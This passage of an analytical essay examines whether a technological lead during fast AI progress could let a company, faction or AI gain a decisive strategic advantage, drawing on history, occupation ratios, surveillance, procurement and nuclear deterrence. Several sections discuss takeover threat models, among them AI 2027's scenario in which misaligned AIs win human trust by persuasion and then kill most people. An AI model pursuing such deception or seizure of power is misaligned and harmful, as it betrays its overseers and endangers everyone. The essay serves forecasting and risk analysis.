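He said he knew less about Ethiopia, but its wars with Italy fit the question well. In 1896 an Ethiopian army of around 100,000 destroyed a much smaller Italian one at Adwa. It had many modern rifles, bought or received from Europeans, including the Italians. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and took the capital within seven months. But it never fully controlled the countryside, and British-led and Ethiopian forces drove it out in 1941.

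A similar dispute arose in 2019 under Kokotajlo's post on soft takeoff. To illustrate a 30-year lead, he suggested that Germany as it was in 1939 could have conquered the world if it had appeared in 1910. A commenter objected that its tanks would "literally run out of gas", because Germany in 1939 didn't have enough fuel or munitions in reserve to complete the conquest and the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied them. Kokotajlo first replied that Germany could conquer western Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganise its economy in a year or two, but then accepted that the commenter might be right.

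The commenter added, citing Martin van Creveld's history *Supplying War*, that European armies before the First World War had lived largely off food and equipment they seized along the way. By 1914, guns and even railway gauges differed too much for that. A modern army therefore can't supply itself from conquered territory as well as Cortés's could. A faction with very advanced drones might capture many factories, none of which could make parts for them.

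The same commenter's other example was the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, which he considered close to a real 30-year gap, because most of Afghanistan's serious weapons were left over from the war against the Soviets. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan, but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

The American war in Afghanistan is substantial evidence about premise 5. In 2001, a few hundred American special forces and CIA officers joined Afghan militias, directed airstrikes for them, and drove the Taliban from the cities in about two months. This is probably the closest modern parallel to Cortés. Twenty years later, the Americans withdrew and the Taliban took the country back. Military advantage had brought victories and allies, as Kokotajlo describes, but the allies could not hold what they had won.

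### How many occupiers?

A commenter called Jay thought that such occupations failed because Western countries sent too few people and didn't keep them there for the decades it takes to build a state. His rule of thumb was "50 occupiers per subject-nation citizen". He must have meant one occupier per 50 citizens, since the research behind the rule gives 20 occupiers per 1,000 inhabitants.

That research began with James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, who argued in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) that the force needed to keep order depends on the number of people it has to protect and control, and very little on the number of guerrillas. Britain had used about 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants in Malaya in the 1950s and in Northern Ireland, while the Americans had policed their zone of occupied Germany with 2.2 constables per 1,000. Quinlivan called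 his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and thought that sufficient numbers were necessary for success but did not guarantee it.

He counted all security forces, though, including local ones. In Malaya, nearly two-thirds of the 111,000 were police and special constables, and some of the soldiers belonged to the Malay Regiment, so "occupiers" is the wrong word for much of the force. An outside power needs far fewer of its own people if it can recruit locals.

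The figure became famous because of Iraq. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), Quinlivan calculated that 25 million Iraqis would require 500,000 foreign troops, far more than the United States and its partners sent. Small Wars Journal recounts that the US Army put the ratio into its counterinsurgency manual in 2006 but had dropped such benchmarks by 2014. The ratio was always a loose guide, and one later statistical estimate put the chance of success at 50% with 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants and 75% with 40.

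Even as a loose guide, a ratio of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 people makes world takeover look very hard for a small group. Controlling about 8 billion people would take 160 million soldiers and police, several times the number of soldiers in all the world's armed forces. If everyone were as cooperative as the Germans of 1945, it would still take nearly 18 million. An army also needs five human soldiers for every one it deploys if they are to have two years at home between six-month tours.

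Another commenter countered with the example of British India, which had about 125,000 colonists in 1861 and 166,000 in 1921, or roughly one per 2,000 Indians. At that ratio, 4 million people could rule the world, and a group of 1,000 could rule 2 million. The British could rule with so few people because most of their soldiers and administrators were Indian.

Jay thought the explanation was the "sheer technological advantage" of British guns and factories. The other commenter replied that the British had lost much of that advantage by training Indian soldiers and equipping them with modern weapons. Grease on the cartridges of a new rifle helped set off the mutiny of 1857, so the rebels were not short of modern guns. Afterwards the British took artillery away from Indian soldiers and kept about 80,000 of their own soldiers in the country, twice as many as the East India Company had relied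 on.

This commenter thinks so few people could rule India because they were skilled at keeping command of an army and a country made up mostly of people outside their own group. That seems right, and it's a serious difficulty for a small group that relies on a technological lead. To rule cheaply, the group has to arm local people, and then it no longer has the weapons to itself.

### Could surveillance replace occupiers?

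Kokotajlo writes that with a large enough lead in command and control, insurgency in occupied regions "would be impossible", because cameras would track everything that moves, at least in the important places. If that were true, an occupier might not need so many people, only enough to act on what the cameras found.

American drones over Pakistan offer some support for Kokotajlo's view. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* finds that in the area the programme covered, insurgent attacks fell by about 9 to 13 a month, from about 21 a month in the year before. The strikes alone can't account for the whole fall. Insurgents who feared being watched stopped moving and communicating freely, and began to distrust one another. This is close to the effect Kokotajlo had in mind, but roughly half the attacks continued. Fieldwork among people who lived under drones has also found that the drones weakened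 communities' own long-standing resistance to insurgents.

The evidence from Afghanistan is more discouraging. The Americans kept surveillance balloons over Kabul that filmed the city day and night. The Intercept's *Days before runaway military blimp another blimp accident in Kabul killed five* (2015) quotes an army report that called them "a great deterrent even if they aren't operational", because people believed the balloons could see everything. But insurgents adapted. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) studied roadside bombs from 2006 to 2014, when America spent heavily on ways to defeat them, and found no evidence that the bombs became less effective.

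All of this surveillance was patchy by the post's standards. Xinjiang, in western China, comes closest to total surveillance. The government there linked street cameras to police databases and divided towns into grids so that staff could watch each part. China Brief's *Chen Quanguo* reports no major incidents of unrest after the government built a dense network of street-corner police stations, although there were smaller knife attacks and reporting from the region was restricted.

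But China used more police in Xinjiang. The government advertised 90,866 security jobs there in one year, and many went to Uyghurs, a practice that China Brief compares to colonial powers' use of native recruits. In 2017, Xinjiang had 478 police and other security staff per 100,000 people, compared with 212 nationally, according to figures from *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold, 2019) cited in *Policing East Turkistan* (Carrdus, 2023). That is nearly 5 per 1,000, excluding the paramilitary People's Armed Police. If one estimate of 200,000 armed police is right, the total was about 13 per 1,000, closer to the ratio in Malaya than to that in occupied Germany. The state also detained an estimated 1.8 million people. China had governed Xinjiang for decades by then, so it already had the officials, courts and prisons that a small group of conquerors would lack.

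AI could reduce some of this labour. Software can already do much of the surveillance, and Kokotajlo expected robots to be far cheaper than soldiers and always to obey orders. Obedient robots would help conquerors more than better cameras would, because the conquerors could police a country without arming its people, and so avoid the bargain the British made in India. No army has anything close to such robots yet. Even with robots to make arrests and guard prisons, the conquerors would still depend on the people who run the farms, hospitals and power stations, unless machines could do those jobs too.

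## How large a lead gives a decisive strategic advantage

Weapons from 20 years ahead help a small group only if its rivals don't have them too. *What a 20-year-lead in military tech might look like* assumes such a gap. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) had tried to show how one could arise. He accepted Christiano's soft takeoff, 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, and still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

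Kokotajlo thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He expressed the mismatch in Elo ratings, which are used in chess, and put the strongest country at least 400 points above that earlier world. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score about 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the points, which is 91% for a gap of 400. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and in a dogfight against aircraft 30 years older, only ammunition would limit the newer planes. But these examples involve single weapons, and when he imagined sending all of 1939 Germany back in time, it ran into the fuel problem.

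If technology advances *s* times faster than usual, a gap of *L* ordinary years takes *L*/*s* calendar years to open. Kokotajlo's 30-year lead becomes 3 calendar years at 10 times the usual pace and 0.3 at 100 times. The table gives the same conversion for the post's 20-year lead and shows how many ordinary years a six-month lead would equal.

| Pace of progress | Calendar time equal to a 20-year lead | Ordinary years in a six-month lead |
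|---|---|---|
| 10 times the usual | 2 years | 5 |
| 30 times | 8 months | 15 |
| 100 times | about 10 weeks | 50 |

Leads of a few months to a few years are common in technology, so Kokotajlo thought one project might gain a decisive lead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. It would use everybody's public research and keep its own secret. He pictured the leading AI companies becoming secretive, with one of them a year ahead until leaks, spies and sales cut its lead to six months. He wrote that six months would by then be like 15 to 150 years. At 10 to 100 times the usual pace, it would be only 5 to 50 years, so either he was assuming even faster progress by that stage or he made a mistake. A six-month lead equals the post's 20 years only if progress is 40 times faster than usual.

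The value of a lead of a given number of years also depends on the period. In the comments on the weapons post, Kokotajlo said that a 20-year lead matters much more today than in 1500, and probably more than in 1900. A commenter replied that it should matter less than in 1900 if innovation has stagnated, as some economists believe. O'Hanlon's review of the years after 2000 supports the commenter, though the years since 2020 seem to fit Kokotajlo's view better.

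### The mistake in the 2019 argument

Kokotajlo later realised that he had confused two kinds of lead. A *lead in ideas* is the number of discoveries the leader has that the follower lacks. A *clock-time lead* is how long the follower needs to get to where the leader is now.

Suppose a leader is 30 ideas ahead in a world that produces 10 ideas a year, which gives it a clock-time lead of 3 years. If the world speeds up to 100 ideas a year and the leader is still 30 ahead, its rival can catch up in under 4 months. To stay 3 years ahead, the leader would now need to be 300 ideas ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a 3-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

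How much of the lead survives depends on how much research the projects keep private. If they all keep everything private, the leader's lead in ideas grows as research speeds up, but its lead in time stays the same. Two identical cars accelerating down the same road three seconds apart behave the same way, since the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research speeds up its rivals too, and its lead in time shrinks. Suppose the leader starts 30 ideas ahead, which is a 3-year lead. If it adds 10 ideas to that lead while the world speeds up tenfold, it is 40 ideas ahead, but its lead in time has fallen to about 5 months.

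Kokotajlo therefore withdrew his claim that a leader had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for several years. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years during the takeoff would be decisive. He also guessed that a single corporation could probably get a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

One commenter asked whether a decisive strategic advantage should depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better model. Counting ideas makes the weapons argument clearer. In the example, 20 ordinary years of progress is 200 ideas. A leader with a 30-idea advantage is 3 ordinary years ahead both before and after the world speeds up. Acceleration alone doesn't produce the post's 20-year gap, because the leader still has to find another 170 ideas that its rival lacks.

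The nearest historical case is the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* tentatively treats a 4-year lead in that technology as a decisive strategic advantage, while allowing that a shorter one might have been enough. The United States had roughly that lead but didn't try to conquer the world, so we can't tell from this case whether it could have. The bomb was also a much more abrupt advance than anything on Kokotajlo's list, so a faction would probably need a longer lead in drones and sensors than in nuclear weapons.

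### Companies and countries

Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. He didn't think a company could do the same, since it has no army to stop others from seizing its assets.

Kokotajlo replied that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a corporation that took over the US government through lobbying and activism improved by technology, and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than by war. That is a more plausible route for a company, but better drones would help little until the company already controlled the state.

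By then he was also shifting his forecasting focus from DSA to points of no return. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, his main historical precedent for them is European conquest. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world economic growth didn't pick up until about 1850. Kokotajlo also imagines a cold war in which the superpowers keep most of their best AI research off the market. That would make large leads more likely, because clock-time leads are easiest to maintain when everyone keeps their research to themselves.

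A point of no return is harder to measure than a military lead. One reader suggested using economic output to set an upper bound on the advantage needed, since an AI that controlled more than half of the world's output could probably win by brute force. Nobody in the discussion could offer a lower bound. Kokotajlo hoped to make progress by listing the skills that might be enough and finding a measure for each.

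### An army that buys slowly

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has proposed another way for a large gap to open. In *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*, he suggests that the official military could fall behind because it buys equipment slowly. If technology advances 30 times faster than usual and the military needs three years to field new equipment, its newest weapons will be about a century out of date. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on its military. Davidson suggests that a company or a clique inside the government with technology 30 to 100 years better might be able to defeat that military for $10 billion, a hundredth of its annual budget.

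This avoids the mistake in the 2019 argument. Faster progress shortens a leader's lead over a rival lab in calendar time, but widens the gap between the newest designs and the equipment of an army that still takes three years to buy them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, gave some support to the idea that adoption is the bottleneck. OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) reports him saying that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared the problem to sitting at a feast with your jaw wired shut.

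But the plotters also need time to build their weapons. If technology advances at *s* times the usual pace, and the army's designs are *D* years old when fielded while the plotters' are *d* years old, the plotters' lead equals *s*(*D* − *d*) years of progress at the usual pace. At 30 times the usual pace, plotters who take two years to field a design are 30 years ahead of an army that takes three, but they have no lead if they also take three.

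Davidson doesn't derive the hundredfold saving, and it may be far too optimistic. At the price of Ukraine's cheapest drones, $10 billion would buy 10 million. Ukraine needed a national industry the first time it made a million drones in a year, and a company trying to do the same in secret would have trouble hiding the factories. Armies can also buy much faster when they are frightened, as both sides in Ukraine have shown. Davidson recommends automating military procurement, delaying rapid progress until procurement has caught up, and watching for secret weapons programmes.

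### Could a few months be enough?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if it separates roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. On this view, AI does the research that improves AI, so a small lead keeps growing. This argument is about superintelligence, whereas Kokotajlo's post assumes only advanced-but-not-godlike AI.

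*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, also describes AI much more advanced than the AI in the post. In its darker ending, AIs whose aims differ from their makers' first use persuasion, as Kokotajlo had expected in 2020, to win the trust of companies and governments. In 2030 they kill most people with biological weapons and use drones against the survivors.

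Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario makes the leading AI almost godlike while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If the best AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-best should be able to fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Even a partly effective defence might deter an AI from attacking.

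Buterin thinks defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up, so he wants advanced AI to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded that a rival with trustworthy AI could prepare for any particular attack. But he thought a six-month lead was "probably too big", because the stronger AI might find a strategy the defenders hadn't thought of, or sabotage their preparations. The defenders would also have to win the war. For example, France could protect its power grid from hackers and still face an enormous robot army built in the United States and China. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of one another, but at least one would need AI it could trust, and he expected making it trustworthy to take more than three months.

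Davidson replied in the same discussion that a six-month delay seemed fine, because building physical infrastructure takes years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a lead in AI may not quickly become a lead in drones, because military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has advanced slowly. This is a serious problem for Kokotajlo's list, because most of the weapons on it are supposed to win by numbers.

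Kokotajlo and Davidson compare a six-month lead with different things, the pace of design work and the time it takes to build an army. At 30 times the usual pace, six months is 15 ordinary years of design work. But if both sides need two years to build a robot army, the follower's army is ready only six months after the leader's. The leader would have better designs by then and could in theory stay 15 years ahead indefinitely, but in practice no army can replace most of its equipment every six months.

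The leader may have to win before the follower's first new weapons arrive. Faster progress makes this harder, because it can shrink a lead of 20 years at the ordinary rate of progress to ten weeks without making the war any shorter. Even Cortés needed two years to conquer the Aztec Empire. The leader could use its ten weeks to destroy the follower's factories and laboratories, which might be enough to win against a country without nuclear weapons.

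Kokotajlo would rather see governments coordinate to regulate advanced AI than see anyone try to win such a race, and *AI 2040* is also about delay.

### Copying, theft and sabotage

Followers don't have to discover everything for themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security, where a company at the top level can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. People generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3. A state that stole the leading model could catch up in AI almost at once, if it had the skill and computers to use it. Competitors can also train their own models on the leading model's answers, which is cheaper and doesn't require theft.

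However, a thief who stole the AI would still have to steal or redo the weapon designs and build the weapons. A theft early in the takeoff could prevent a 20-year gap from opening, but one after the leader had filled its warehouses with drones might be too late.

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying wouldn't speed up as much as research, because people and institutions would stay much the same. That seems reasonable for ordinary espionage, but rivals can also discover secrets independently. Pruet and colleagues point out that British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before others published it. A good enough AI could work out a rival's algorithms or weapons physics in the same way. Independent discovery would speed up along with other research, so secrecy might protect a lead for less time than Kokotajlo supposed.

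He also considered whether weaker countries could unite and cut the leader off from their research. He thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking to each other. Any coalition would have to keep its discoveries from the leader, or the leader would use them too. A coalition that succeeded might gain the decisive strategic advantage itself.

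Rivals could also attack the leader. This risk is central to *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman's paper on the race to superintelligence. A state that expects the leader to gain a decisive military advantage has good reason to strike the leader's data centres or chip factories first. The leader escapes this danger only if its rivals don't realise that superintelligence would give it such an advantage, don't know about its project, or think they can win the race themselves.

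One benefit of very fast progress for the leader is that rivals have less time to respond. At 10 times the usual pace, they have two years to notice a 20-year gap opening and act on it, but at 100 times they have only ten weeks. Katzke and Futerman think only an extremely rapid leap could give a decisive advantage, because otherwise other states would keep up or intervene.

### Nuclear weapons

The weapons post mostly leaves nuclear weapons aside because it is about conventional war. One commenter thought deterrence had probably ruled out full-scale wars between large countries. Kokotajlo suggested using his troop-carrying rockets only against countries without nuclear weapons, or launching just one every fifteen minutes, so that an enemy wouldn't mistake them for nuclear missiles. If the launches were spaced out, the enemy could wait to see what each rocket carried, knowing it would still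 have enough missiles left to retaliate.

This might prevent a false alarm, but it gives up most of the surprise, because landing at 40 airports would take almost ten hours. It also doesn't address the harder problem that a government about to lose everything might use nuclear weapons even if it knew the attack was conventional. Katzke and Futerman argue that no advantage over a nuclear power is decisive unless it removes that power's ability to threaten retaliation.

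Better sensors could help do that by finding missile submarines, which three NATO countries and Russia rely on. Pruet and colleagues describe how AI might help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make networks of very sensitive magnetic detectors more practical. Nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough when they wrote.

After finding the submarines, the attacker still has to destroy nearly all of them at once, along with the missiles and bombers on land. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would destroy all ten only 60% of the time. Even at 99% each, at least one would survive about one time in ten, and one submarine can destroy many cities.

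The attacker could try to shoot down whatever survived, but *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 space-based interceptors. Building such a system would take years, during which the other side could add warheads or find other ways to deliver them. The essay concludes that an American lead in AI would "probably not" overcome China's deterrent, because China has advanced AI of its own and could keep improving its forces. Russia would be more vulnerable in the long run, and smaller nuclear powers would be even more vulnerable.

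That verdict applies to leads far larger than 20 years as well as smaller ones, so it counts heavily against the idea that the weapons on Kokotajlo's list would be enough for world conquest. A 20-year gap could still be dangerous if it opened suddenly. The same essay describes a hypothetical case in which the United States acquired fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers, and both sides were tempted to strike first.

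The lead an attacker needs also depends on its values. A commenter on the essay pointed out that an AI might accept losing 99% of its own side if the rest could rebuild from backups. A democratic government would want near certainty that it would lose no cities. The AI could therefore act on a much smaller lead than the government could, even with identical weapons.

Nuclear deterrence also offers little protection against a takeover from within. A president can threaten Moscow or Beijing with nuclear weapons, but can hardly use them on a company or a military faction in Washington. If such a group won, it would gain control of the country's nuclear arsenal, but other nuclear powers could still deter it from extending its control to other countries.
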